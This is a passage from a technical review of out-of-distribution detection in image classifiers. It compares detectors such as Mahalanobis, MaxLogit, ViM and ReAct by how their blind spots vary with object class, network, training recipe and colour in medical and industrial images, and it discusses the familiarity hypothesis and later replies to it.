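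### Fur seals, doughnuts and cupcakes

The experiment paired eleven detectors with 26 classifiers. The miss rates below are FPR95 as defined in image classification, with one threshold for all 64 classes.

Some of the eleven are small variations on the standard scores. MaxLogit uses the largest logit without applying the softmax. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing the energy. The cosine score uses the angle between an image's feature vector and the nearest class average, and ignores the vector's length. Relative Mahalanobis takes the usual Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images.

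ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines logits and features. It takes $z^{\perp}$, the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions in which training images vary, and turns its length into a logit for an imaginary extra class:

$$u(x)=\frac{e^{v}}{e^{v}+\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}},\qquad v=\alpha\lVert z^{\perp}\rVert$$

The constant $\alpha$ rescales the length so that, over the training images, $v$ has the same average as the largest real logit.

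The best pairing was the Mahalanobis score on a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. It missed 27.5% of images on average across the classes, but 0% of California pitcher plants and 98% of Galápagos fur seals. The table lists five difficult classes, the known class that the networks most often confused each one with, and the miss rates on the ViT.

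| Unfamiliar class | Usually taken for | Mahalanobis | Lowest and highest of the eleven detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% | 76% to 100% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% | 88% to 100% |
| Doughnut | Bagel | 84% | 74% to 97% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% | 73% to 99% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% | 22% to 100% |

All eleven detectors missed most of the fur seals, spiders, doughnuts and quesadillas, so adding a second score to the first would help little on those classes. It could help more on spaghetti, because ReAct missed 22% of it while nearest neighbours and both cosine scores missed all of it.

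The photographs contain enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions. Bitterwolf and colleagues also ran a ViT that classifies images into the roughly 21,800 classes of ImageNet-21K, which include "fur seal". It labelled 92% of the images correctly and called only 6% sea lions. The ViT in the table had also trained on ImageNet-21K before its final training on the 1,000 classes. After that final training, none of the eleven scores could recover the distinction for more than a quarter of the seals.

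Clear blind spots appear when two detectors have the same average. On ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, MaxLogit missed 41.1% on average and ViM 41.5%. Their misses on individual classes were far apart, and they changed again on the ViT:

| Unfamiliar class | MaxLogit, ConvNeXt | ViM, ConvNeXt | MaxLogit, ViT | ViM, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupcakes | 85% | 10% | 63% | 19% |
| Rosybells (a flowering plant) | 72% | 23% | 28% | 2% |
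| Long-tailed silverfish | 17% | 94% | 28% | 36% |
| Shuttlecock | 8% | 76% | 4% | 37% |
| Gramophone | 0% | 61% | 2% | 2% |
| Marbled newt | 93% | 86% | 94% | 80% |
| Average over all 64 classes | 41.1% | 41.5% | 37.8% | 32.6% |

On ConvNeXt, one detector beats the other by at least 75 points on cupcakes and loses by at least 75 points on silverfish. A system that raised an alarm whenever either detector did, with both thresholds unchanged, would miss at most 10% of the cupcakes and at most 17% of the silverfish. It would still miss at least 79% of the newts, because both detectors must miss at least that share of the same newts.

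A detector can miss most images of a class on one network and few or none on another. ViM missed 61% of the gramophones on ConvNeXt and 2% on the ViT. The Mahalanobis score missed 88% of the gramophones on ConvNeXt and none on the ViT, and its miss rate on Windsor chairs fell from 97% to 15%. Energy missed 25% of the chairs on both networks. Anyone who tested only on the ViT would have concluded that the Mahalanobis score is good at detecting Windsor chairs.

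An average improvement can also hide losses on individual classes. On the ViT, replacing maximum softmax probability with MaxLogit cut the average miss rate from 51.9% to 37.8%, but the rate rose from 68% to 88% on Lumholtz's tree-kangaroo and from 76% to 91% on the two-toed amphiuma, a kind of salamander. Most of the gain came from classes that were already fairly easy.

Each class contains between 31 and 176 images, usually about 100, so gaps of 60 or 70 points are far too large to be sampling error. The gaps could still depend on random variation in training, because the experiment used one published copy of each network.

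### Black frames, white frames and stripes

Bitterwolf and colleagues also generated 17 kinds of artificial image, 400 of each, which they call unit tests. Some are plain black, white or grey, as a camera might produce when it breaks or something covers the lens. Others are coloured stripes, smooth blobs or noise. A detector fails a test if it misses more than 10% of the images, which is a lenient standard because the images contain no objects.

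Some of the feature-based scores that did well on photographs often failed. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. On ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image as familiar, while maximum softmax probability flagged them all as unfamiliar. The two cosine scores each failed several tests on only 7 networks, and one of them also had the lowest average miss rate on photographs on 13 of the 26 networks.

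The Mahalanobis score on the ViT, the best pairing on photographs, passed every test. ViM on the same ViT accepted all the white images, 46% of the grey ones and none of the black ones. Image types may therefore have to be divided finely. On ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis score missed all the black frames but only 3% of frames in random plain colours, so a test set of coloured frames would not have revealed the failure.

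One possible explanation is that a blank image produces weak activations throughout the network. Its feature vector would then lie near the centre of all the training data, where it can be closer to some class average than an ordinary photograph is. The vector's length would not affect a score based on angles. This conjecture would also fit the gramophones and shuttlecocks, which the Mahalanobis score missed on ConvNeXt and the cosine score caught. It does not fit the silverfish, which the cosine score missed too.

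The opposite failure also occurs. On BiT, an older type of convolutional network trained on ImageNet-21K, maximum softmax probability failed 11 of the 17 tests and accepted 93% of the images made by shuffling and then smoothing a photograph's pixels. Mahalanobis, ViM and nearest neighbours failed none of the 17.

Training can change which images a detector misses, even when the architecture stays the same. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ConvNeXt with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K. With pretraining, the Mahalanobis detector's miss rate fell from 87.5% to zero on horizontal stripes and from 100% to 3% on plain-coloured frames, but it missed every black image.

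### Known objects in the unfamiliar set

Earlier test sets for ImageNet classifiers were much less clean than NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each common test set for objects from the known classes, leaving out unclear cases. In Places, a set of 50 kinds of scene, 59.5% of the images showed such an object. The figure was 57.0% for Species, 41.6% for SSB-Hard and 25.6% for Textures. It was below 5% only for OpenImage-O and a set of plants from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings.

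Some of these known objects came in with whole classes. For example, Places includes "hayfield", but "hay" is an ImageNet-1K class. Others appeared by chance, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky, a plate next to a table knife, or a zebra in the Textures category "striped". Test sets for object detectors have similar problems.

Such images create false blind spots. A perfect detector would flag every image without a known object and pass 95% of the others. On Places it would appear to miss about 57% of the unfamiliar images, because 59.5% of them contain a known object and 95% of 59.5% is 56.5%. In a table of results by class, hayfields would look like a serious weakness, even though the detector was recognising the hay.

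A comparison by class can credit a weaker network with a strength it doesn't have. In one Species photograph, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges. The ViT recognised the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, so the image counted as a miss. ResNet-50, an older and weaker network, classified the same image as a squirrel monkey, but with confidence below the threshold, so the image counted as a success.

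Removing the contaminated images lowered the measured miss rate of every detector compared, but by different amounts. On Species, the ViT's miss rate fell by 25.6 percentage points with maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. Contamination had therefore hidden part of the difference between the two detectors. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the images counted as misses on Species actually contained a known object.

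The ranking of detectors also changed. On the ViT, ViM was best on the older sets, but Mahalanobis was best on NINCO, where relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. Contamination may not be the only cause, because NINCO also contains different classes. Still, a blind spot found on one of the older sets is doubtful until someone checks the missed images.

### New classes and new appearances

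Clean labels do not remove differences in how the photographs look. Most of NINCO's images come from iNaturalist and other sources outside ImageNet, and their framing, sharpness or backgrounds may differ from those of the training photographs. A detector could flag a photograph of an octopus because of these differences and still be scored as having detected an unfamiliar animal.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to separate the two effects with 31,807 images in 637 classes. They took the images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected the same way as ImageNet-1K, so the photographs should look alike and differ only in what they show. They removed the known classes and all broader and narrower categories related to them. They also removed every living thing, because the biological categories overlap inconsistently. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand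 and dropped "viola", for example, because people cannot reliably tell violas from violins in photographs.

The comparison set was ImageNet-R, which shows known ImageNet classes in unfamiliar styles. The ImageNet-R images and the images of new classes were each divided into 100 groups by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, as measured by a separate network that had not trained on ImageNet. At equal distances, recent detectors such as energy, ViM and ReAct separated the restyled familiar objects from ImageNet-1K better than they separated the new classes.

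In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich changed neither its class nor the network's prediction, but it lowered the rank of the image's ViM score among the ImageNet-OOD images by 38.4% and of its ReAct score by 39.6%. Both detectors therefore scored the image as considerably less familiar. Yang and colleagues also attached detectors to untrained networks with random weights. These detectors still responded strongly to changes in appearance, which cannot be due to any knowledge of classes.

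Across nine detectors and 13 network architectures, the newer methods were barely better than maximum softmax probability at detecting new classes. This seems to conflict with NINCO, where the Mahalanobis score roughly halved the ViT's misses. One difference between the test sets is that more than half of NINCO's classes are species, while ImageNet-OOD has none. The large gains on NINCO also came mostly from networks that had first trained on ImageNet-21K. On a ResNet-50 without that training, the Mahalanobis score missed 85.9% on NINCO, compared with 72.4% for maximum softmax probability. The results therefore conflict less than they first appear to, although some of the detectors' success on NINCO may still come from the look of the photographs.

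Detectors' scores also depend on how hard an image is to classify. Suppose a network mistakes a poorly lit spaniel for a setter and is unsure of its answer. Maximum softmax probability will tend to flag the spaniel as unfamiliar. A detector that scores it as familiar gets a better AUROC, even if it is no better at noticing new objects. Yang and colleagues attribute the newer methods' gains on earlier benchmarks to this effect. Such gains count as progress for an engineer who is looking for new classes and wants the spaniel to pass, but not for one who is trying to prevent wrong answers and wants a warning.

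Krumpl and colleagues measured this sensitivity by comparing unfamiliar images first with correctly classified familiar images, then with misclassified ones. Averaged over their networks and data types, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability was 90.7% in the first comparison and 67.7% in the second. Nearest neighbours fell only from 89.1% to 84.0%. GRAM, which compares correlations among a network's features at several depths with those recorded on training images, scored 89.7% both times. The three scores therefore measure partly different things, even where their overall results are close, so they are likely to fail on different images.

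### One architecture, fifty-six training recipes

The comparison between ConvNeXt and the ViT changed the architecture and the training at once. Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed. All 56 of their networks are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K, and they differ only in the training recipe, such as the distortions applied to the images or the length of training. On each network they ran 21 detectors against eight test sets of four types:

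- near: SSB-Hard and NINCO
- far: iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O
- extreme: handwritten digits and small grey pictures of clothing
- synthetic: the NINCO unit tests

Multiplying these out gives 9,408 AUROC figures. An analysis of variance divides their total spread among the possible causes, in the same way as the earlier separation of detector and type effects but with the network as a third factor:

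| Source of the spread | In plain words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | Some types are harder for everyone | 34.22% |
| Network and detector | A detector suits some networks and not others | 21.05% |
| Network | Some networks suit detectors in general | 9.69% |
| Network, detector and data type | A detector has trouble with one type, but only on some networks | 8.66% |
| Detector | Some detectors are better overall | 7.08% |
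| Detector and data type | A detector has trouble with one type on networks in general | 5.30% |
| Network and data type | A network makes one type harder for detectors in general | 3.39% |
| Remainder | Differences among test sets of the same type | 10.62% |

The interaction between detector and data type is the most direct measure of selective failure in this study. At 5.30%, it is nearly as large as the 7.08% for the detectors' overall quality. Knowing which type of data a detector handles badly is therefore almost as useful as knowing how good it is on average.

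This share depends heavily on the digits and clothing. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the extreme type, the share fell to 2.60%. So some of the selective failure involves images that a camera in ordinary use would hardly ever produce. But the four types are very broad, and dividing the images by object class could well give a larger share. Cupcakes and silverfish both belong to "near", for example, so MaxLogit's failure on one and ViM's on the other would largely cancel out before the analysis began.

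The three-way share of 8.66% is weaker evidence than it seems for blind spots that change with training. The term covers so many combinations of network, detector and type that it would absorb a good deal of spread even if no such effect existed. Judging by the remainder, about 7.5 of the 8.66 points would appear anyway. The same correction takes only about 2.5 points off the 21.05% for network and detector, and almost nothing off the 5.30%.

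The interaction between network and detector also stayed large when Krumpl and colleagues left out one type of data at a time. It never fell below 16% of the total, and it rose to about a third without the near type, on which most detectors did poorly. Contamination may have contributed to those poor results, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found many known objects in SSB-Hard.

Changing the training recipe can ruin a detector such as ReAct. On ordinary networks, familiar images produce a fairly constant average activation, while unfamiliar ones produce lower but more erratic activations. ReAct exploits that pattern by capping the peaks, but newer recipes disturb it. MixUp trains on blends of two images, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, and a recipe called TorchVision 2 uses both along with other measures. All three make the classifier more accurate and compress its features.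 The table gives miss rates on iNaturalist.

| Training recipe | Classifier's accuracy | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

With the original recipe, ReAct missed about half as many images as the plain largest logit, but it missed more than the largest logit with TorchVision 2. An engineer who upgraded the classifier for accuracy and kept ReAct as the detector would go from missing one unfamiliar plant in six to missing almost nine in ten.

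Krumpl and colleagues describe detectors such as ReAct and SCALE as specialists. SCALE rescales activations according to the share of their total that comes from the largest ones. It had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely and were near their best on the original training recipe. GRAM had an average rank of 6.54 and a narrower spread. Its AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower than on the original network, which makes it a generalist. The 95% confidence intervals for the two ranks overlap slightly, so SCALE's better rank is only weak evidence in its favour. GRAM is the safer choice for a network trained in some new way, but SCALE may be better if somebody can test it on that network.

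The study does not repeat each recipe from several random starts, so some of the differences between networks could be luck. Four of the networks allow a rough check, because they were trained on deliberately disturbed images with tiny or no disturbances, which made their recipes nearly identical. Their AUROCs, averaged over all detectors and test sets, lay between 88.4% and 88.9%, while the average for TorchVision 2 was 74.3%. Variation as small as that among the four cannot explain the large differences between recipes, though luck might matter more for a single detector on a single class.

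Even the best choice of layers for a detector depends on the unfamiliar data. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) combined Mahalanobis scores from four depths of a ResNet and learned a weight for each. Tuning on SSB-Hard produced different weights from tuning on NINCO, although both contain near-OOD images for the same 1,000 classes. A detector that uses only the last layer is therefore biased toward the kinds of difference that survive to that depth, and training affects which ones do.

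A blind spot is therefore a property of a detector and a network together. The Mahalanobis score misses gramophones on one ConvNeXt but not on one ViT, and its trouble with stripes disappeared when ConvNeXt had trained on more data. Retraining can remove a known blind spot or create a new one, so after each retraining engineers have to reset the detector's threshold and measure its misses by object type again.

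## Medical and industrial images: detectors that favour objects resembling the model's target

A network trained to sort skin lesions into malignant and benign learns to respond to the lesion and much less to the skin around it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues found that this affects which foreign objects an OOD detector catches. Most detectors did better when the object's colour resembled the lesion's. Researchers usually assume the reverse, that an unfamiliar input is harder to detect the more it resembles the training data.

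The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people watched basketball players and counted the passes among those in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments showed that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it looks like what they are following.

### Ink and colour charts beside skin lesions

Most of the evidence comes from ISIC, a public collection of skin photographs. Some show ink marks on the skin or a colour chart (a coloured reference patch near the lesion). Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers on 25,266 photographs without ink, charts or rulers, then measured how well detectors flagged photographs with ink or a chart. These are covariate shifts, because the lesion is still either malignant or benign, but classification accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with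 purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink.

They ran similar tests on chest X-rays and on MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured products, where the foreign objects were ink marks on pills and metal nuts. In all, they labelled 11,355 images by colour and tested 40 detectors in 3,795 settings on seven benchmarks. They trained each classifier 25 times with different random seeds.

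A chart's colour counted as similar if it was within 90 units of the average lesion colour, a reddish brown, on the usual red-green-blue scale. This made red, orange and yellow charts similar, and blue, green, grey and black ones dissimilar. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since yellow was 86 units away and the grey or white charts were 100. For ink, red was compared with all other colours.

The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink than on black ink. Its AUROC was 77.0% on red ink and 63.6% on green, purple and black ink together.

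The largest gap depends on the photographs with red ink alone, of which there were only 22, compared with 1,481 with purple and 839 with black. Retraining the network 25 times shows that the gap recurs in new networks, but every run used the same 22 photographs. An AUROC of 77% from so few images has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The chart sample is much larger, with 947 similar and 1,186 dissimilar charts, but the Mahalanobis score's gap is smaller there, at 96.7% against 95.4%.

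The figures are also somewhat better than a hospital could expect, because Anthony and colleagues reported the settings, including the network layer, that worked best for each kind of object. A hospital could not choose settings this way, since it would not know which object was coming. The choice of layer matters a great deal, because in some layers of ResNet-18 red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

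### Repainted charts and darkened hearts

Photographs with red charts might differ from those with blue charts in other ways, such as the camera or the clinic. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues repainted the charts by shifting the average of each colour channel, which left the texture intact. Repainting the red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8%. Repainting the other charts in the average lesion colour raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%.

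Most other feature-based detectors showed the same pattern. Black paint lowered AUROC for 16 of the 17 tested, and lesion-coloured paint raised it for 12. However, repainting can change more than the resemblance to a lesion. The AUROC of the residual score, which measures the part of a feature vector outside the main directions of the training data, fell from about 93% to 67% with black paint and to 70% with lesion-coloured paint.

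The second control changed the classifier's target but kept the same foreign objects. The heart looks bright on an ordinary chest X-ray. Anthony and colleagues trained one set of networks to recognise enlarged hearts on ordinary X-rays, and another on copies in which they had darkened the heart by scaling its brightness by one third. They then added squares of varying brightness at random positions, each covering 1% of the image.

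With the ordinary networks, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was on average 6.31% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. With the networks trained on dark hearts, the pattern reversed, and AUROC was 4.28% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. This control is the more convincing one because, if bright squares were simply easier to detect, AUROC would have been higher for them with both sets of networks.

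### Which detectors lose most

Feature-based detectors lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC across the ink and chart tests when the colour was dissimilar, while confidence-based detectors lost 1.5. Individual feature-based detectors lost between 1.5 and 15.8 points, and no confidence-based detector lost more than 3.5. Only one of the 40 detectors performed no worse with dissimilar colours on any of the three skin tests (ink, charts and repainted charts). It compares each image with a diffusion model's reconstruction, and took almost five seconds per image, compared with about 12 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis score.

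A detector can have a small gap and still perform poorly. The table gives AUROC on the ResNet-18. The study classifies ViM, which adds an imaginary class to the logits, as confidence-based. NuSA scores the part of the feature vector that has no effect on the logits, and WeiPer repeatedly perturbs the last layer's weights.

| Detector | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
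| Mahalanobis (feature-based) | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Nearest neighbours (feature-based) | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| NuSA (feature-based) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 56.2% | 53.2% |
| Maximum softmax probability (confidence-based) | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| ViM (confidence-based) | 75.3% | 74.5% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| WeiPer (confidence-based) | 74.6% | 73.8% | 75.7% | 76.5% |

On charts of either colour group, the Mahalanobis score beats every confidence-based detector by at least 18 points. On ink other than red, 12 of the 13 confidence-based detectors beat it, ViM by 11 points. This reversal is good evidence that their blind spots are complementary. However, whether a detector is feature-based or confidence-based only roughly predicts which objects it will miss. NuSA is feature-based, but it had the highest AUROC in either family on ink other than red and did little better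 than guessing on charts.

The pattern also depends on the network. On a Vision Transformer, a feature-based score that compares an image's isolation with that of its neighbours reached 76.5% on ink other than red. No confidence-based detector exceeded 72.6%, so an engineer using that network would have less reason to add one.

Anthony and colleagues did not merge separate detectors, but they tested three methods that come close: ViM, a multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis score, and a deep ensemble. The multi-layer version scored 77.4% on red ink and 63.7% on other ink, almost the same as the ordinary score, so it had the same weakness. The deep ensemble scored almost the same on red ink as on other ink, but reached only about 60% on charts. Even a system that could use the better of Mahalanobis and ViM on every image would be mediocre on ink other than red, because neither exceeds 75%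 there.

The industrial results show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. On pills, nearest neighbours scored 93.3% on red ink (12 images) and 86.2% on yellow ink (6 images). On metal nuts, it scored 71.0% on one colour and 36.9% on the other, with 8 images of each. The two nut colours, blue and black, were 40.9 and 45.1 units from the nut's average colour, on either side of the threshold of 42 that separated similar from dissimilar colours. One table in the study's supplement also labels blue as the similar colour, while the captions of other tables label black as similar, so it is unclear which colour the detectors favoured.

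### Colour along directions that vary anyway

Anthony and colleagues trace the effect to the way feature-based detectors weight different directions in feature space. The Mahalanobis score divides each squared deviation by the variance of the training images in that direction. If $d_k$ is an image's distance from the class average along the $k$-th main direction of variation, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance there, the score is

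$$\sum_k \frac{d_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

As an invented example, a shift of 6 units along a direction with variance 36 adds 1 to the score, as much as a familiar image adds on average. A shift of 1 unit along a direction with variance 0.04 adds 25. Skin photographs differ widely in colour. If a network encodes colour along high-variance directions, even a drastic change of colour adds little to the score.

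To test this, they found the main directions of variation in the training images and measured how well each one separated similar from dissimilar objects. In an early layer of the ResNet-18, directions that separated the colours better tended to have larger variance, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.47.

This explains only part of the effect. It shows why black ink's colour adds little to its Mahalanobis score, but red ink's colour should also add little, because it is close to that of a lesion. Something else must make red ink stand out. A network trained on lesions may respond strongly to anything lesion-coloured. A red pen stroke has the wrong shape for a lesion, so it might produce an unusual combination of those responses, while a black stroke would produce few of them. The study did not test this explanation.

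### Removing the colour directions or varying the colours

One repair removes the colour-sensitive directions before computing the score. The detector replaces the feature vector $z$ with

$$z_\perp=(I-UU^\top)z$$

where the columns of $U$ are the five directions that best separate similar from dissimilar colours. Anthony and colleagues found these directions using colour charts and then tested the repair on ink. The table shows four feature-based detectors. FeatureNorm uses the length of the feature vector, NAN is a variant of it, and XOOD-M works with extreme feature values.

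| Detector | Red ink, before | Other ink, before | Red ink, after | Other ink, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 75.8% |
| FeatureNorm | 75.1% | 52.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| NAN | 75.6% | 48.5% | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| XOOD-M | 80.8% | 63.9% | 68.5% | 61.0% |

For the first three, the gap almost disappears because detection of the other colours improves while detection of red ink stays the same. The repair adds about two milliseconds per image. XOOD-M gets worse on both colours, and on charts it falls from above 84% to about 60%.

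The result depends on how many directions are removed. Removing two raised the Mahalanobis score on other ink only to 67.0%, and removing ten lowered it to 59.4% and brought red ink down to 53.7%. Five worked best in a comparison on the ink photographs themselves, so a different object might need a different number. Finding the directions also requires foreign objects labelled by colour, which an engineer may not have.

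The Mahalanobis score's AUROC on other ink rose by 12 points, which is puzzlingly large. If the score already discounts the colour directions, removing them should change little. Perhaps ink photographs look more ordinary than real ones along those directions, so that including those directions lowered their scores. The best-performing layer may also have changed.

The other repair randomly varies the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training photographs so that the network relies less on colour. With strong variation, the Mahalanobis score rose from 77.0% to 87.3% on red ink and from 63.6% to 75.2% on other ink, but the gap between the two barely narrowed. The classifier's accuracy also fell by 5.5 points, which is a large loss for a medical system.

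The same training, meant to make the classifier less sensitive to colour, made maximum softmax probability worse at detecting red ink, which is similar in colour to the lesions. Its score on red ink fell from 69.8% to 58.4%, while its score on other ink rose by three points. On the Vision Transformer, even mild variation lowered the score on red ink from 69.2% to 48.8%, no better than guessing, and left the score on other ink almost unchanged.

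### Missing features in place of new ones

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) gave an earlier and more general account of what detectors miss. They propose that logit-based detectors succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. They mainly studied MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit as the score.

The logit for class $k$ is a weighted sum $\sum_j w_{k,j}z_j$ of the network's features. Suppose a feature responds to feathers and has a positive weight for "bird". A picture of a sofa does not activate it, so the logit for "bird" stays low. The sofa may have many properties that no bird has, but nothing in training required the network to detect them. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes activated about ten features above a fixed threshold, while images from the other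 four classes activated about six.

Dietterich and Guyer checked whether the missing activity came from the object rather than the background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and dogs, and held out seven other kinds to serve as unfamiliar objects. In each photograph of a known object, they heavily blurred the object and left the surroundings sharp. A feature whose activity changed must depend at least partly on the object.

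They then examined which features lowered the largest logit on unfamiliar objects. In the most extreme image, features that normally respond to the object and support its class accounted for 6.23 units of the drop. Features that normally become less active when the object is present, and that count against the class when active, accounted for 1.11, and the two remaining types together for 0.18. Across all 857 unfamiliar images, the first type explained nearly all the variation in the score. On the images scored as least novel, features of the first type responded more strongly than they did to an average known object.

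The first of the hypothesis's three predictions was that MaxLogit would beat the Mahalanobis score. MaxLogit gives weight only to features that matter for a particular class, while the Mahalanobis score uses one weighting for all classes. MaxLogit had an AUROC of 88.3% on unfamiliar CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 59.7% for the Mahalanobis score. On a difficult set of 1,000 unfamiliar ImageNet classes, the figures were 73.2% and 51.5%. However, the prediction does not hold in general. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis score missed fewer images than MaxLogit when the network was a Vision Transformer with broader pretraining, and in the skin tests it easily beat the confidence-based detectors on charts.

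The second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would cause false alarms. When Dietterich and Guyer compared unfamiliar objects with blurred known ones instead of sharp ones, AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, warns that a system trained only to detect unusual objects may also struggle with changes in lighting, viewing angle or occlusion.

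The third prediction was that more varied training would help, because it would teach the network more specific features. A network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes detected ten unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of 75.7%. Adding 80 other classes to the training data, while still computing the score from the original ten logits, raised this to 88.6%. The Mahalanobis score on the network trained with all 90 classes reached only 58.8%.

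If the hypothesis is right, a detector will miss an unfamiliar object that appears beside a familiar one, since all the familiar features are still there. It should also be easy to hide an unfamiliar object by altering pixels to raise any one logit. Dietterich and Guyer expect little from ensembles whose members learn much the same features, and argue that the members need different representations. The results of the skin tests are consistent with this, as a deep ensemble of five networks improved on maximum softmax probability by only about three or four points on both ink and charts.

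### Agreement and conflict between the two accounts

The familiarity hypothesis predicts that detectors will miss a colour chart next to a lesion. The lesion still activates the features that support "malignant" or "benign", so the logits show little sign of the chart. Maximum softmax probability performed close to chance on charts, and their colour made a difference of only about two points. According to both accounts, a network's training task limits what its detectors can detect. Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment in which kittens that saw only vertical or only horizontal lines while growing up were later almost blind to the other kind.

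The evidence conflicts over whether resemblance to the model's target helps or hurts detection. Under the familiarity hypothesis, an unfamiliar object that shares many features with a known class should be harder to detect. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) supports this with a classifier of handwritten digits, for which characters from other alphabets are harder to detect than noise because they share more features with digits. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses "familiarity trap" for the tendency of classifiers to confidently mistake new categories for similar known ones. For example, every detector on NINCO mistook fur seals for sea lions. Yet red ink, which shares its colour with lesions, was easier to detect than black ink.

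Part of the conflict disappears if we separate objects that replace the classifier's target from objects that appear beside it. A fur seal replaces a sea lion and supplies most of the expected features. Red ink appears beside a lesion, which still supplies the expected features, so the ink can only add to or disturb them. A distance score can flag both unusually strong and unusually weak responses, whereas MaxLogit flags only weak ones. This would explain why lesion-like colour helps feature-based detectors most, but neither study tested this explanation directly.

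A second difference is where the information gets lost. Under the familiarity hypothesis, much of the loss occurs in the network, which never learns features for new things. In the skin tests, however, removing five directions from the existing features raised the Mahalanobis score on other ink from 63.6% to 75.8% without retraining, so the network had encoded something useful about that ink that the detector failed to use. If detectors often waste information like this, better scoring methods could recover some of it, but missing features would require different training or a second network.

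### Replies to the familiarity hypothesis

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, argue that the last layer discards much of the useful information. For each class, that layer gives small weights to features that matter mainly for other classes, so an unfamiliar object can activate those features strongly and hardly change the class's logit. This idea, which they call the attenuation hypothesis, explains why logits reflect only the absence of familiar features, even when the network has detected unexpected ones.

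For the predicted class $m$, their score joins the feature vector $F$ to the same vector after multiplication by the class weights, $H_m=F\odot W_m$. It compares the joined vector $C_m$ with its average $\hat\mu_m$ over the training images of that class:

$$S(x)=\lambda_m(x)\cdot\tfrac12\left(1+\cos(C_m(x),\hat\mu_m)\right)$$

Here $\lambda_m$ is the largest logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a high score means the image is familiar. In one ImageNet class, known images had an average logit of 8.96, while the unfamiliar NINCO images that the network most confidently put in that class averaged 8.14. Their average COSTARR scores, 0.65 and 0.37, are much easier to tell apart.

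Rabinowitz and colleagues measured performance with a curve that rewards both classifying known images correctly and rejecting unfamiliar ones. On NINCO with a large Vision Transformer, the area under this curve was 0.803 for COSTARR, 0.755 for maximum softmax probability and 0.709 for MaxLogit.

Combining the two vectors contributed little to this success. On NINCO, the unweighted features alone scored 0.809 and the full method 0.812 with Hiera, a modern network, compared with 0.681 and 0.699 with ResNet-50. Most of the benefit came from comparing features with a class average, as older feature-based scores also do. The results are averages over whole datasets, so they do not show whether COSTARR removes particular blind spots such as the fur seals.

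Rabinowitz and colleagues also question one observation behind the familiarity hypothesis, that unfamiliar objects produce shorter feature vectors. They point out that an earlier detector, PostMax, worked well by assuming the opposite, and conclude that neither direction holds for every network and class.

In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) divide an image's features into several groups, each meant to capture one object or part, and classify each group separately. They then check whether the resulting combination of labels occurred in the training images. For one picture of a dog and a shark in the sea, a standard network was 52.9% confident in its answer, and the new method lowered that confidence to 20.8%.

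The method uses a different score depending on whether the groups all agree, form a combination seen in training, or form a new one. With a 200-class version of ImageNet, 54.9% of familiar images had combinations seen in training, while 67.9% of far-OOD plant photographs had new ones. Its average AUROC was 2.1 points higher than the next-best method's on one network and 0.7 points higher on another. The method might help less with skin photographs, where a classifier with only two labels has few combinations to compare.

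Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try to detect the new features themselves. They use a type of network whose whole computation on a given image reduces to a single linear transformation, $\theta(x)$. The better this transformation lines up with the image, the more of the image it accounts for. Their novelty score measures the remainder:

$$G(x)=1-\cos(\theta(x),x)$$

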